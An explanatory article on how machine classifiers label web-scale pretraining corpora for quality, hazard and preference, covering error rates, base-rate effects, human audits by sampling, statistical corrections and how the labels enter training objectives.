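# What happens when an imperfect classifier labels an entire pretraining corpus

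## How a machine comes to label every document

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the model's predictions fit a very large body of text called the corpus. Most of this text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007.

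The raw web makes poor training material because much of it is boilerplate, gibberish or duplicate pages, and some of the rest is abusive or explains things that developers would prefer a model not to learn. There is too much of it for people to sort by hand. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes an open corpus of 18.71 billion documents. At a minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 156,000 years to go through it once.

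Developers therefore leave the sorting to a classifier, a program that is small by the standards of language models and gives each document a numerical score. A threshold turns the score into a label, so documents on one side count as good (or educational, or safe) and those on the other do not. The classifier that scores every document is called the labeller. Developers expect some of its labels to be wrong. Training on cheap, partly wrong labels instead of careful human ones is called weak supervision, and pretraining on a machine-labelled corpus is weak supervision on a very large scale.

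Precision and recall measure how well a labeller does. Suppose that 50 pages in 1,000 are unwanted, and that the labeller flags 60 pages, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged pages that are unwanted, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of unwanted pages that it flagged, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The 20 acceptable pages it flagged are false alarms, and the 10 unwanted pages it didn't flag are missed documents. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. People often combine precision P and recall R into a single figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

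### From a written definition to a labelled corpus

FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 dataset, is a well-documented early example of how such labels come about. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built it to collect the educational pages from FineWeb, their web corpus of 15 trillion tokens (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024).

Penedo and colleagues started by defining educational value in a prompt, with plain-English instructions for scoring a page from 0 to 5, adding points as it meets successive criteria. Writing a prompt takes little effort, but a mistake in it affects every document, because the later steps only test how faithfully a machine applies the definition. They worried that highly technical pages such as research abstracts would crowd out the rest, so their prompt favors grade-school and middle-school knowledge. This is a sensible choice,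 though it means that a handful of people decided what a model should learn from.

Next, a large language model, called the annotator, uses the prompt to score a sample of documents. Penedo and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 460,000 random pages. This step costs the most per document. In *MuRating* (2025), a similar multilingual project, having GPT-4o pick the more educational text in each of 300,000 pairs cost $9,740, or about three cents a pair.

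Any leanings the annotator model has enter the labels at this step. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students score each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the annotator model, a later Llama of the same size as FineWeb-Edu's annotator. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores changed most when a machine reworded them. Human checks at this step tend to be very small. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), which adopted the FineWeb-Edu scale, used 511 documents with three human scores each as its ground truth.

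A 70-billion-parameter annotator is far too slow to label the full corpus, so Penedo and colleagues used its scores to train a smaller model. They took an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression on top of it with 410,000 of the scored pages, keeping the other 50,000 for testing. The embedding model has 110 million parameters and a window of 512 tokens, so the later part of a long page has no effect on its score. At a threshold of 3, the labeller reached an F1 of 82%, which could mean that precision and recall were both 82%, or that they were 95% and 72%. Llama's scores served as the truth in this test, so the F1 doesn't measure how often people would agree with the labels.

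Training a small model to copy a large one loses some distinctions and keeps others. In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), the AI company Essential AI labelled web pages in twelve categories and measured how well the large annotator and the small labeller each agreed with reference labels from two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used a variant of Cohen's kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. On a random sample, average kappa fell from 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter annotator to 0.71 for the 0.5-billion-parameter labeller. The average hid larger changes in individual categories. Kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.27 for the category that records debris from converting web pages into plain text, and rose from 0.52 to 0.72 for technical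 correctness.

The last step is to run the small labeller on the whole corpus. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 hours on H100 processors to score FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages at 3 or above, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total. Essential AI used some 90,000 processor-hours to label 23.6 billion documents. Based on the speeds given in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, its larger annotator model would have needed at least 4.7 million, which is why a small labeller is used. This step adds the risk that the corpus contains text unlike the annotated sample. All 460,000 of FineWeb-Edu's annotated pages came from one Common Crawl snapshot from early 2024, but the labeller then scored 96 snapshots going back to at least 2013.

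The method spread because it improves scores on the tests that developers care about. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of science questions, it scored 57% compared with 46%.

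Some developers skip the annotator model. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi labelled 80,000 examples from exam questions and instruction data as "good" and 80,000 random web pages as "bad". They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is cheaper, but any excellent page in the random sample is mislabelled as "bad". They accept this because they assume that most web pages are not excellent. Other developers still use the older method of paying people to label examples. NVIDIA's *quality classifier deberta* was trained on 22,828 web samples that human annotators had sorted into high, medium and low quality.

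### The same idea at the scale of 2026

The corpus of 18.71 billion documents belongs to Marin, an open project that trains language models in public. It started as 152 open datasets holding 25.25 trillion tokens. According to Held, the team first removed duplicates, which took out 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens. They then removed every document that overlapped with a benchmark, which took out another 13.66 billion tokens. After that, they labeled the remaining documents.

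Each surviving document gets two labels, a topic and a quality band. To assign the topic, an embedding model places the text near one of 5,000 cluster centres, and a lookup table merges the clusters into 40 topics, according to the model card from Marin (2026). For quality, a separate trained model scores the document, and the pipeline divides the scores into five bands, with different cut-offs for code, prose and mathematics. Combining the 40 topics with the five bands gives 200 buckets. The team then trained more than 1,000 small models on different blends of the buckets, fitted a regression that predicts benchmark results from the blend, and used it to guide how often each bucket should appear in the large model's training data.

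Marin's labeller has less power than FineWeb-Edu's. A page it places one band too low will usually still appear in training, though too often or too rarely, whereas a hard threshold might have deleted it. Held thinks low-quality documents are still useful because much of a model's real-world input is messy. However, most of Marin's tokens come from datasets that a few large organisations, including Hugging Face and NVIDIA, had already prepared. Earlier labellers will have removed some pages before Marin's scorer ran, and reweighting cannot restore them.

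### Random and systematic error

The harm from wrong labels depends heavily on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. An error is random here if the chance of a wrong label depends on nothing about the document's content except, possibly, its true class. Real labellers seldom make errors this way, but a hypothetical storage fault could. Suppose it hits one document in fifty and overwrites its label with that of another document picked at random. If a tenth of the corpus is good and the labels were otherwise right, a good document is mislabelled 1.8% of the time and a bad one 0.2% of the time. The rates differ between the classes, but within each class every document is equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever its content.

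A systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of text. To produce one deliberately, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's labeller rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas, and about 6% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Part of the rise could be deserved, because a rewrite may remove clutter and make a page easier to learn from, and they concede that automatic rewriting is noisy. Still, the score is supposed to measure educational content, and it changed with the presentation. A model trained on the accepted pages would learn from too much encyclopaedic prose, whatever its worth, and collecting more pages would not reduce the effect, because the same labeller would score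 them.

### Quality, hazard and preference

The labels in use cover at least three different senses of "good" data. A quality label estimates whether training on a text will make the model more capable. A hazard label records whether the text deals with a subject the model should not learn, such as making biological weapons. A preference label estimates whether people would want a model to produce such text. A clear textbook chapter on culturing a dangerous pathogen scores high on quality but is hazardous. A stream of insults teaches nothing dangerous, but few people want a model that talks that way. Most product listings are harmless and inoffensive but of little use for training.

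Quality labels are the most common, and their name is the least precise. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which scored web pages with six quality classifiers and four topic classifiers, defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document is for pretraining, itself a proxy for benchmark scores, and explicitly not as the document's merit. Definitions differ enough that a labeller can look good by its own definition and useless by another. When the AI company Reflection tested FineWeb-Edu's labeller for *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the labeller scored an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good document outscores a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The test set was small, and Reflection's staff had picked its pages by hand to expose particular failures, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. On ordinary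 web pages judged by Reflection's own annotator model, the same labeller scored 0.66.

Reflection also appears to hold the largest publicly described corpus with quality labels. It attached first-pass classifier scores to 97 billion documents, and the English, code, mathematics and science portion alone contains 111 trillion tokens. The company later trained better quality classifiers but applied them only to the about 19 trillion tokens that had survived other filters. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023) offered 30 trillion tokens with more than 40 ready-made quality annotations. *propella-1* (2026) labels over three billion documents for many separate properties, at 27 documents a second per processor.

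Hazard labels are harder to assess because developers disclose less about them. Most frontier laboratories do some safety filtering of this sort, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The largest published figure comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which says Alibaba's Qwen team annotated over 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and "safety". The report doesn't explain what "safety" covers, so it may not strictly be a hazard label. Smaller projects disclose more. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers searched a corpus for keywords linked to biological threats and sent only the documents with two or more hits to a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples. The classifier stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Screening by keyword saves computation but lowers recall, because a dangerous document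 that avoids the keywords never reaches the classifier. Another project, Safety Pretraining, extended labels from 10,000 examples to 600 billion tokens.

Preference labels require a different kind of model, called a reward model. Its developers show people pairs of answers from a language model, record which answer they prefer, and train a second model to give preferred answers higher scores. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied such scores to the pretraining text itself. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the method, which tags each sentence or line x "good" if its reward R(x) is at least a threshold t and "bad" otherwise.

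Going by publicly reported figures, corpora with preference labels are at least thousands of times smaller than those with quality labels. One of the fine-tuning experiments in the thesis used 1.6 billion tokens. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, reports models trained on about two million tagged examples of 2,048 tokens, roughly four billion tokens in all, but those tags described the content without rating it. Rallio adds that Google used the same technique in its PaLM 2 model, but gives no amount. A larger preference-labelled corpus may therefore exist, inside a company or in a paper that few have noticed. One reason for the gap is probably that scoring every line with a reward model is slow. Another may be that reward models learn from answers to questions, and most web pages are not written as answers.

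## How many labels are wrong, and what a human audit can show

The base rate of a class is its true share of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's labeller accepted about 9% of tokens as educational. Hazardous text is much rarer, probably well under 1% of the web. When a class is that rare, a labeller can score very well on a test and still mislabel an enormous number of documents.

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and 0.1% of them, or 10 million, are hazardous. The labeller has a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable documents it flags) of 1%. It catches 9.8 million hazardous documents and misses 200,000. It also flags 99.9 million of the 9.99 billion acceptable documents, so only 8.9% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

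Now suppose that its developers test the same labeller on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 acceptable documents. It flags 980 of the hazardous ones and 10 of the others, so its precision is 99% and its F1 is 98.5%. Precision differs so much between the test and the corpus because it depends on the base rate π as well as on the recall r and the false-alarm rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, false alarms outnumber the correct flags unless f is even smaller. A published precision or F1 therefore means little without knowing what share of the test documents belonged to the class. Accuracy is even less informative. This labeller labels about 99% of the corpus correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would label about 99.9% correctly.

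The number of extra false alarms for each missed document avoided depends on the threshold and on how much the scores of the two classes overlap. The table assumes that the scores in each class follow a bell curve, with both curves equally wide and spaced so that one threshold gives the figures above.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Missed documents | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
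| 9.85% | 99.9% | 10,000 | 984 million | 1% |
| 1% | 98% | 200,000 | 99.9 million | 9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 985,000 | 10 million | 47% |
| 0.01% | 75% | 2.5 million | 1 million | 88% |

Reducing the missed documents from 200,000 to 10,000 would add almost 900 million false alarms, about 9% of the corpus. This estimate is also optimistic, because the bell curves put most of the missed documents only a little below the threshold. A real labeller may almost never flag a certain kind of unwanted text, and if it scores that text near zero, no usable threshold will catch it.

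Developers who filter out hazardous text usually accept false alarms so that they miss fewer hazardous documents. One reason, given in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), is that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little mislabelled hazardous text might teach them a dangerous capability.

### Error rates of real labellers

Shilov and colleagues also cite the best-known error figures for a hazard labeller. They write that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* achieved only 44% precision at 98% recall, which led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. The numbers are correct, but they are for the first stage of the pipeline, a list of 6,178 keywords, and not for the trained classifier that forms the second stage. The project's stronger filter removed every document with two or more of these keywords, which was 8.42% of the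 pretraining documents.

The 44% doesn't apply to the corpus either, because about 36% of the documents in that test set belonged to the target class, far more than on the web. They were mostly research papers on sensitive topics, along with versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The test set also included web pages, but the researchers drew these from pages the keyword list had already flagged. The list could not miss any of them, so the 98% recall comes from the papers and their rewrites. Nobody has published the list's recall on ordinary web pages.

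The project's own counts imply that the keyword filter's precision on web pages is about 11%. The annotator model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged about 75,000 of the flagged pages and put some 8,500 of them in the target class. The second-stage classifier gives a similar figure. When a document also had to score at least 0.5 on that classifier, the share of pretraining documents removed fell from 8.42% to 0.94%, or about one in nine of those with keywords. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

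In the same project, lowering the threshold more than doubled the share of documents removed from the last phase of training, which used a smaller and more scientific set of documents. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of them, and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%. The keyword list alone removed 9.36%. The researchers chose the low threshold because they preferred to filter too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that their false-alarm rates are probably high. The documents removed at that setting included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that Covid cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

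Other projects have made the same choice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter for text about AI systems, tuned for recall, that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used the labeller from the Safety Pretraining project, which rates each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They treated documents rated 3 or above as harmful, which was 4.7% of the distinct documents. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate a sample. Of 975 documents that the labeller had put at level 5, Claude put 2.7% at that level and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, spam, safety data sheets and source code. Claude gave 85% of the sampled level 3 documents a lower rating, which took them out of the harmful class.

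Claude checked the classifier's labels in this audit, so the figures would be different if people had done the rating. But even if Claude was too lenient, it is hard to believe that most of the level-5 documents were severe. False alarms do fairly little harm in the main design of Minder and colleagues, because they added a short ethical commentary to flagged documents and left them in the corpus. They sampled only flagged text, so, as they point out, the audit can't estimate how many harmful documents fell below the threshold.

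Anthropic's filtering study shows how a test on artificial documents can mislead. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules
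- a pair of models, one of them specialised in harmful text, with a document flagged if the specialised model predicts it much better than the ordinary one
- fastText, a very cheap classifier based on words and word pairs
- a list of names that warrant caution

They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless text by answering ordinary biology and chemistry questions. For the harmful text, a version of the model trained only to be helpful answered questions from a hazard benchmark. The prompted Claude scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model with 0.94.

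Claude had the best test score but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues ran the small model on everything and tried Claude as a second check. They then trained language models on the filtered text. The filter was meant to make models worse at answering hazardous questions, but with the second check, the resulting model did slightly better on them than one trained on unfiltered text. The small model worked better on its own, and adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

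They also varied the threshold and measured the effect on the trained model. Overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt ordinary biology and chemistry. At the threshold they highlight, 0.939, accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the tests of useful knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The other two thirds could come from documents the filter missed or from permitted science that helps with the same questions, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The team read samples of flagged text and found that they matched the target, which checks the filter's precision but not its recall.

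More realistic test documents don't entirely solve the problem. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a Russian and English language model, describes two quality labellers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same several hundred thousand machine-labelled documents. They had similar test scores but ranked documents quite differently, especially those that the larger one scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to the training data gave the most consistent benchmark gains, so Yandex concluded that the smaller labeller had been rejecting valuable text.

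### Reading a random sample

People can look for missed documents by reading a random sample of what the labeller kept. This is also one of the few ways people can oversee a labeller directly. If a share q of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. When readers find none, setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

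If a sample of 3,000 kept documents contains no hazardous ones, the bound is 0.1%. The labeller in the worked example keeps 9.89 billion documents, so the bound allows for about 10 million hazardous documents among them, which is as many as the whole corpus held before filtering. Even a labeller that flagged nothing would pass this audit one time in twenty.

The true number of missed documents in the example is 200,000, or about one in every 49,000 kept. A reviewer spending a minute on each kept document would need about five months of full-time work, on average, to find one. Estimating the total to within 20% would require finding about 100 of them, which would take around 40 years.

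Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless document in 1,000, there will be about 49 false finds for every real one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the model's false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. A second reading of each find would remove most such mistakes, and it would take little time because there are so few finds.

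Using a language model as the reviewer makes large samples affordable. At Pinterest it cut the cost of labelling more than tenfold. But the model may make the same mistakes as the labeller, particularly if the labeller learned from a similar model. It would then pass the same bad documents, and the audit would miss them however large the sample was.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. People can estimate precision by reading only flagged text, but to estimate recall they need a sample of all the text, with enough bad documents in it to see what share the labeller caught. The two can differ widely. Bluesky, a social network, publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so outsiders can check them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed with 83.7% of the flags they checked. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the service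 had flagged only 22.2% of those the annotators considered harmful. Anyone who had checked only the flagged posts would have thought the service was working well. The recall estimate is rough, because it is based only on the harmful posts that happened to be among the 1,000.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) gives the sample size needed to estimate recall. If people label N random documents, the variance of the estimate is about r(1 − r)/(Nπ), where r is the recall and π is the base rate of hazardous documents. For the labeller in the worked example, estimating recall with a standard error of one percentage point takes 196,000 documents, while estimating accuracy with the same standard error takes 99. Halving the base rate doubles the sample needed for recall, because reviewers have to read twice as many documents to find the same number of hazardous ones.

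Another approach is to start with documents known to belong to the class. Yandex used a search engine to find pages that answered its factual test questions, confirmed that training on them raised the scores, and then looked for them in its corpus. It had never collected 41% of the pages, and its filters had discarded another 24%, leaving 35%. The filters had therefore removed about four in ten of the pages that reached them. This test of recall takes little work, and the result here was poor, but it covers only the kinds of document that someone thought to search for.

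### Sampling by score

Auditors can find more hazardous documents with the same amount of reading if they sample documents with high scores, which are more likely to be hazardous, more often than the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, they count a document that had a probability p of being drawn as 1/p documents in the estimate. A find from a thinly sampled group therefore adds much more to the total than one from a heavily sampled group. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor.

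Pinterest samples each item with probability proportional to its number of views multiplied by (s^γ + ε), where s is a risk score from an existing classifier. A larger γ concentrates the sample on risky items. The small constant ε gives even items with a score of zero some chance of selection, and without it the method would lose its guarantee. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that produces enough finds, because in their simulations precision gets much worse when γ is far above 2.

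Marchant and Rubinstein use adaptive importance sampling. Reviewers label a small batch, those labels update a statistical model's estimate of where the rare class lies, and the next batch comes from where labels should reduce the uncertainty most. On a fixed labelling budget, their method matched or beat four alternatives in six of seven tests.

Sampling by score works poorly for errors that the labeller makes with high confidence. Suppose that 150,000 of the 200,000 missed documents are among the 1% of kept documents closest to the threshold, and that the other 50,000 are confident errors scattered among the remaining 9.79 billion. Auditors read 5,000 documents from each group. In the first group, they can expect to find seven or eight missed documents, enough for a rough estimate. In the second, they have about a one in 40 chance of finding any. About 39 audits out of 40 will therefore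 put the total near 150,000 and leave out the confident errors. In the other audit, a single missed document from the second group will represent almost two million documents, and the estimate will exceed two million. The average over many audits is correct, but a developer normally runs only one.

The usual margins of error do little to reveal this. If the second group produces no finds, the standard formula gives that group a margin of error of zero, although the 3/n rule would allow up to 5.9 million missed documents there. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) found in simulations that a common type of interval based on a bell-curve approximation can become unstable when the sample is small and the class is rare. Pinterest's system flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted finds so that experts can check those items, but this helps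 only in the one audit in 40 that produces such a find.

Some auditors look for missed documents among those most similar to flagged ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test set that includes the 1,000 unflagged Bluesky posts closest in meaning to flagged ones, as likely cases of missed harm. This should be an efficient way to find missed documents that resemble flagged ones. It is a bad way to find kinds of text that the labeller always misses, since they may not resemble anything it has flagged.

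### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

The methods so far use the labeller's scores only to decide what people should read. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, put the machine labels into the estimate itself. Let Ŷ be the machine label of a document and Y the human one, with 1 for hazardous and 0 for acceptable. The machine labels all N documents and people label a random sample of n. The estimated share of hazardous documents is

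θ̂ = (average of Ŷ over the corpus) − (average of Ŷ − Y over the human sample)

The first average has almost no sampling error but is biased by the labeller's mistakes. The second average estimates this bias, and subtracting it gives a result that is right on average, however bad the labeller is. The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N)

where σ²₁ is the variance of Ŷ − Y and σ²₂ is the variance of Ŷ. With billions of machine labels, the second term practically vanishes. The width then depends on n and on how much the labeller's errors vary. If errors are rare compared with the quantity being estimated, a few human labels go a long way.

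In the worked example, the labeller flags 1.097% of the corpus, eleven times the true share of 0.1%. Taking its labels at face value would give this wrong answer with hardly any apparent uncertainty. Prediction-powered inference removes the bias by combining the labeller's output with human labels, but it greatly increases the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance in terms of the labeller's recall and false-alarm rate. With the example's figures, it is about ten times the variance from using the human labels alone. Given 10,000 human labels, the estimate from those labels alone would have a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. The combined estimate would have a margin of about 0.2 points, twice the share being measured. The auditors would do better to ignore the labeller, because its false alarms outnumber the hazardous documents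 ten to one, and using its output adds more variation than it removes.

The PPI++ refinement multiplies the machine labels by a weight, which is close to zero when they carry little information. At best, this reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by a fraction ρ², the square of the correlation between human and machine labels. In the example, where the labeller has 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate and the base rate is 0.1%, ρ² is only 0.087, so the variance falls by less than 9%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a machine judge below 0.2 too poor to use. These rules of thumb come from simulations of small AI evaluations, but the labeller in the example falls well below both thresholds.

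The method is far more useful for common classes. If half the corpus belonged to the class, the same labeller would have a ρ² of about 0.94, and the combined estimate would need roughly a sixteenth as many human labels. The method is therefore better suited to quality labels than to hazard labels. High agreement with people does not justify skipping the correction. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which researchers ran statistical tests directly on machine scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement with people was "almost perfect". The software that accompanies the paper does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels.

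An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates the true share θ from the flagged share p, the measured recall r and the measured false-alarm rate f: θ = (p − f)/(r − f). With the example's figures, this gives (1.097 − 1)/(98 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true share. If the auditors had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues use the correction at Pinterest when the false-alarm rate is large enough to matter. They measure the error rates on samples drawn in the same way as the main one. The rates on a convenient test set could be quite different, as they were for the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*.

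None of these corrections can account for missed documents that people never read. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the example corpus contains 0.2 missed documents on average, so about four samples in five have none. When a sample has none, the estimated correction reflects only false alarms. Replacing yes-or-no labels with well-calibrated scores would help near the threshold, where a middling score suggests that the label may be wrong. In a blind spot, the score is close to zero for hazardous and harmless documents alike, so people have to count the missed ones by hand.

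## How the labels enter training, and what the model then learns

A wrong label does no harm until training uses it. Its effect then depends on the training objective, the quantity that the training algorithm tries to make as large as possible. In ordinary pretraining, this is the log-probability that the model, π, gives to the corpus. For a document made up of segments x₁, x₂ and so on, which could be sentences or lines of code, the objective is

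L = Σᵢ log π(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how well the model predicts a segment from the text before it. The objective favours imitating everything in the corpus, including insults and bad code. Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of changing the objective, all using a machine score R(xᵢ) for each segment.

### The objectives

Filtering leaves the formula alone and drops documents. In Korbak and colleagues' version, a document counts only if its average score is above a threshold t:

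L = log π(x) if the average of R(xᵢ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

Conditional training keeps every document and puts the "good" or "bad" tag, cᵢ, before each segment:

L = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

The model learns to predict the tags along with the text. To get good text later, users begin the prompt with the "good" tag.

Unlikelihood training also keeps everything, but it trains the model against the flagged segments:

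L = Σ₍good segments₎ log π(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) + α Σ₍bad segments₎ Σⱼ log(1 − π(xᵢⱼ | earlier tokens))

Here xᵢⱼ is token j of segment i, and α sets the strength of the second term. That term grows as the model gives less probability to the tokens of a flagged segment. It covers every token, so training on a flagged sentence lowers the probability of its harmless words as well as the insult. A false alarm therefore wastes a piece of good text and also trains the model not to write it.

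Reward-weighted regression has no threshold. Each segment gets a weight that rises exponentially with its score:

L = Σᵢ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) log π(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

A smaller β makes the weights more unequal. For toxicity, R is minus the estimated probability that a sentence is toxic, so it runs from −1 to 0. A sentence with R = −1 counts 37% as much as one with R = 0 when β = 1, but less than 0.01% as much when β = 0.1.

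Advantage-weighted regression compares the score with an expectation. The model has an extra output, V, that estimates at each token what score the segment will get. The weight depends on the difference, Aᵢⱼ = R(xᵢ) − Vᵢⱼ:

L = α Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(Aᵢⱼ/β) log π(xᵢⱼ | earlier tokens) − (1 − α) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − R(xᵢ))²

The second part trains V to predict the score, and α now sets the balance between the two parts. A mildly rude sentence gets more weight in a vicious argument than in a polite one, because in the vicious argument it scores higher than V predicts.

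Another option, which Korbak and colleagues did not test, is to mask the loss on flagged tokens:

L = Σⱼ mⱼ log π(xⱼ | x₁…xⱼ₋₁), where mⱼ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for the rest

Masking flagged tokens lets the model read them as context but doesn't train it to produce them. Masking a whole document amounts to filtering it out. Minder and colleagues built their filtered comparison model this way so that it would process the same batches of text as their other models. They also tried masking the harmful documents while training on the ethical commentaries they had inserted. On their test of whether a model follows its written values, the result was close to that of a model with ordinary pretraining. The commentaries seem to work only if the model also learns to predict the documents they discuss, at least at the 1.7-billion-parameter scale tested.

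### What an ideal model learns from the labels

If a model has unlimited data and capacity, Bayes' rule gives what it learns from filtered text. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the corpus, and let a(x) be the labeller's acceptance function, the probability that it marks x as good. The text that survives the filter has the distribution

P(x | accepted) = P(accepted | x) P(x) / P(accepted) = p(x)a(x)/Z

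where Z is the share of the corpus that the labeller accepts, the sum of p(x)a(x) over all texts. The average log-probability of the training text is highest when the model's distribution matches that of the text exactly. The ideal model therefore ends up at

q(x) = p(x)a(x)/Z

Conditional training leads to the same distribution. The log-probability of a tag and a text splits as log π(c, x) = log π(c) + log π(x | c), so the ideal model learns how common each tag is and, separately, what text follows each tag. The text that follows "good" is the text that the labeller accepted, so its distribution is again q.

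Reward-weighted regression gives the same formula with exp(R(x)/β) in place of a(x). Advantage-weighted regression does too if V depends only on the text before each token, because V then scales the weight of every possible next token by the same factor and cancels out. Masking applies the formula one token at a time.

Human preference doesn't appear in q. If h(x) is the probability that people would approve of x, the distribution they want is p(x)h(x) divided by its total. q matches this distribution only if a(x) is proportional to h(x). A labeller that rejected all of the bad text and a random half of the good text would meet this condition. With unlimited data, losing good text is harmless unless the losses fall more heavily on some kinds of text than on others.

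The size of the corpus doesn't appear in q either, so collecting more data doesn't change the target.

Dividing q(x) by p(x) gives a(x)/Z, so a kind of text becomes more common whenever the labeller accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts the corpus as a whole. This can happen even when the text is bad and the labeller rejects some of it.

Filtering and conditional training reach the same q only if the labeller judges the same units of text for both. Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents by their average score, but tagged individual sentences for conditional training. A long, friendly article with one vicious sentence would probably pass the filter, and the model would learn that sentence too. Conditional training would tag the sentence "bad".

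### An example with four kinds of text

Suppose a corpus contains good text, most of it in standard English and a little in dialect, and two kinds of bad text. The crude kind is full of swearing and threats. The polite kind is just as unwelcome but calmly worded, such as an article that argues for denying an ethnic group medical care. The labeller relies too much on tone and vocabulary. The table gives its acceptance rates and the make-up of the text under each tag.

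| Kind of text | Share of corpus | Acceptance | Share of "good" text | Share of "bad" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good | 80% | 0.99 | 90.8% | 6.3% |
| Good, in dialect | 5% | 0.60 | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| Crude bad | 10% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 74.2% |
| Polite bad | 5% | 0.90 | 5.2% | 3.9% |

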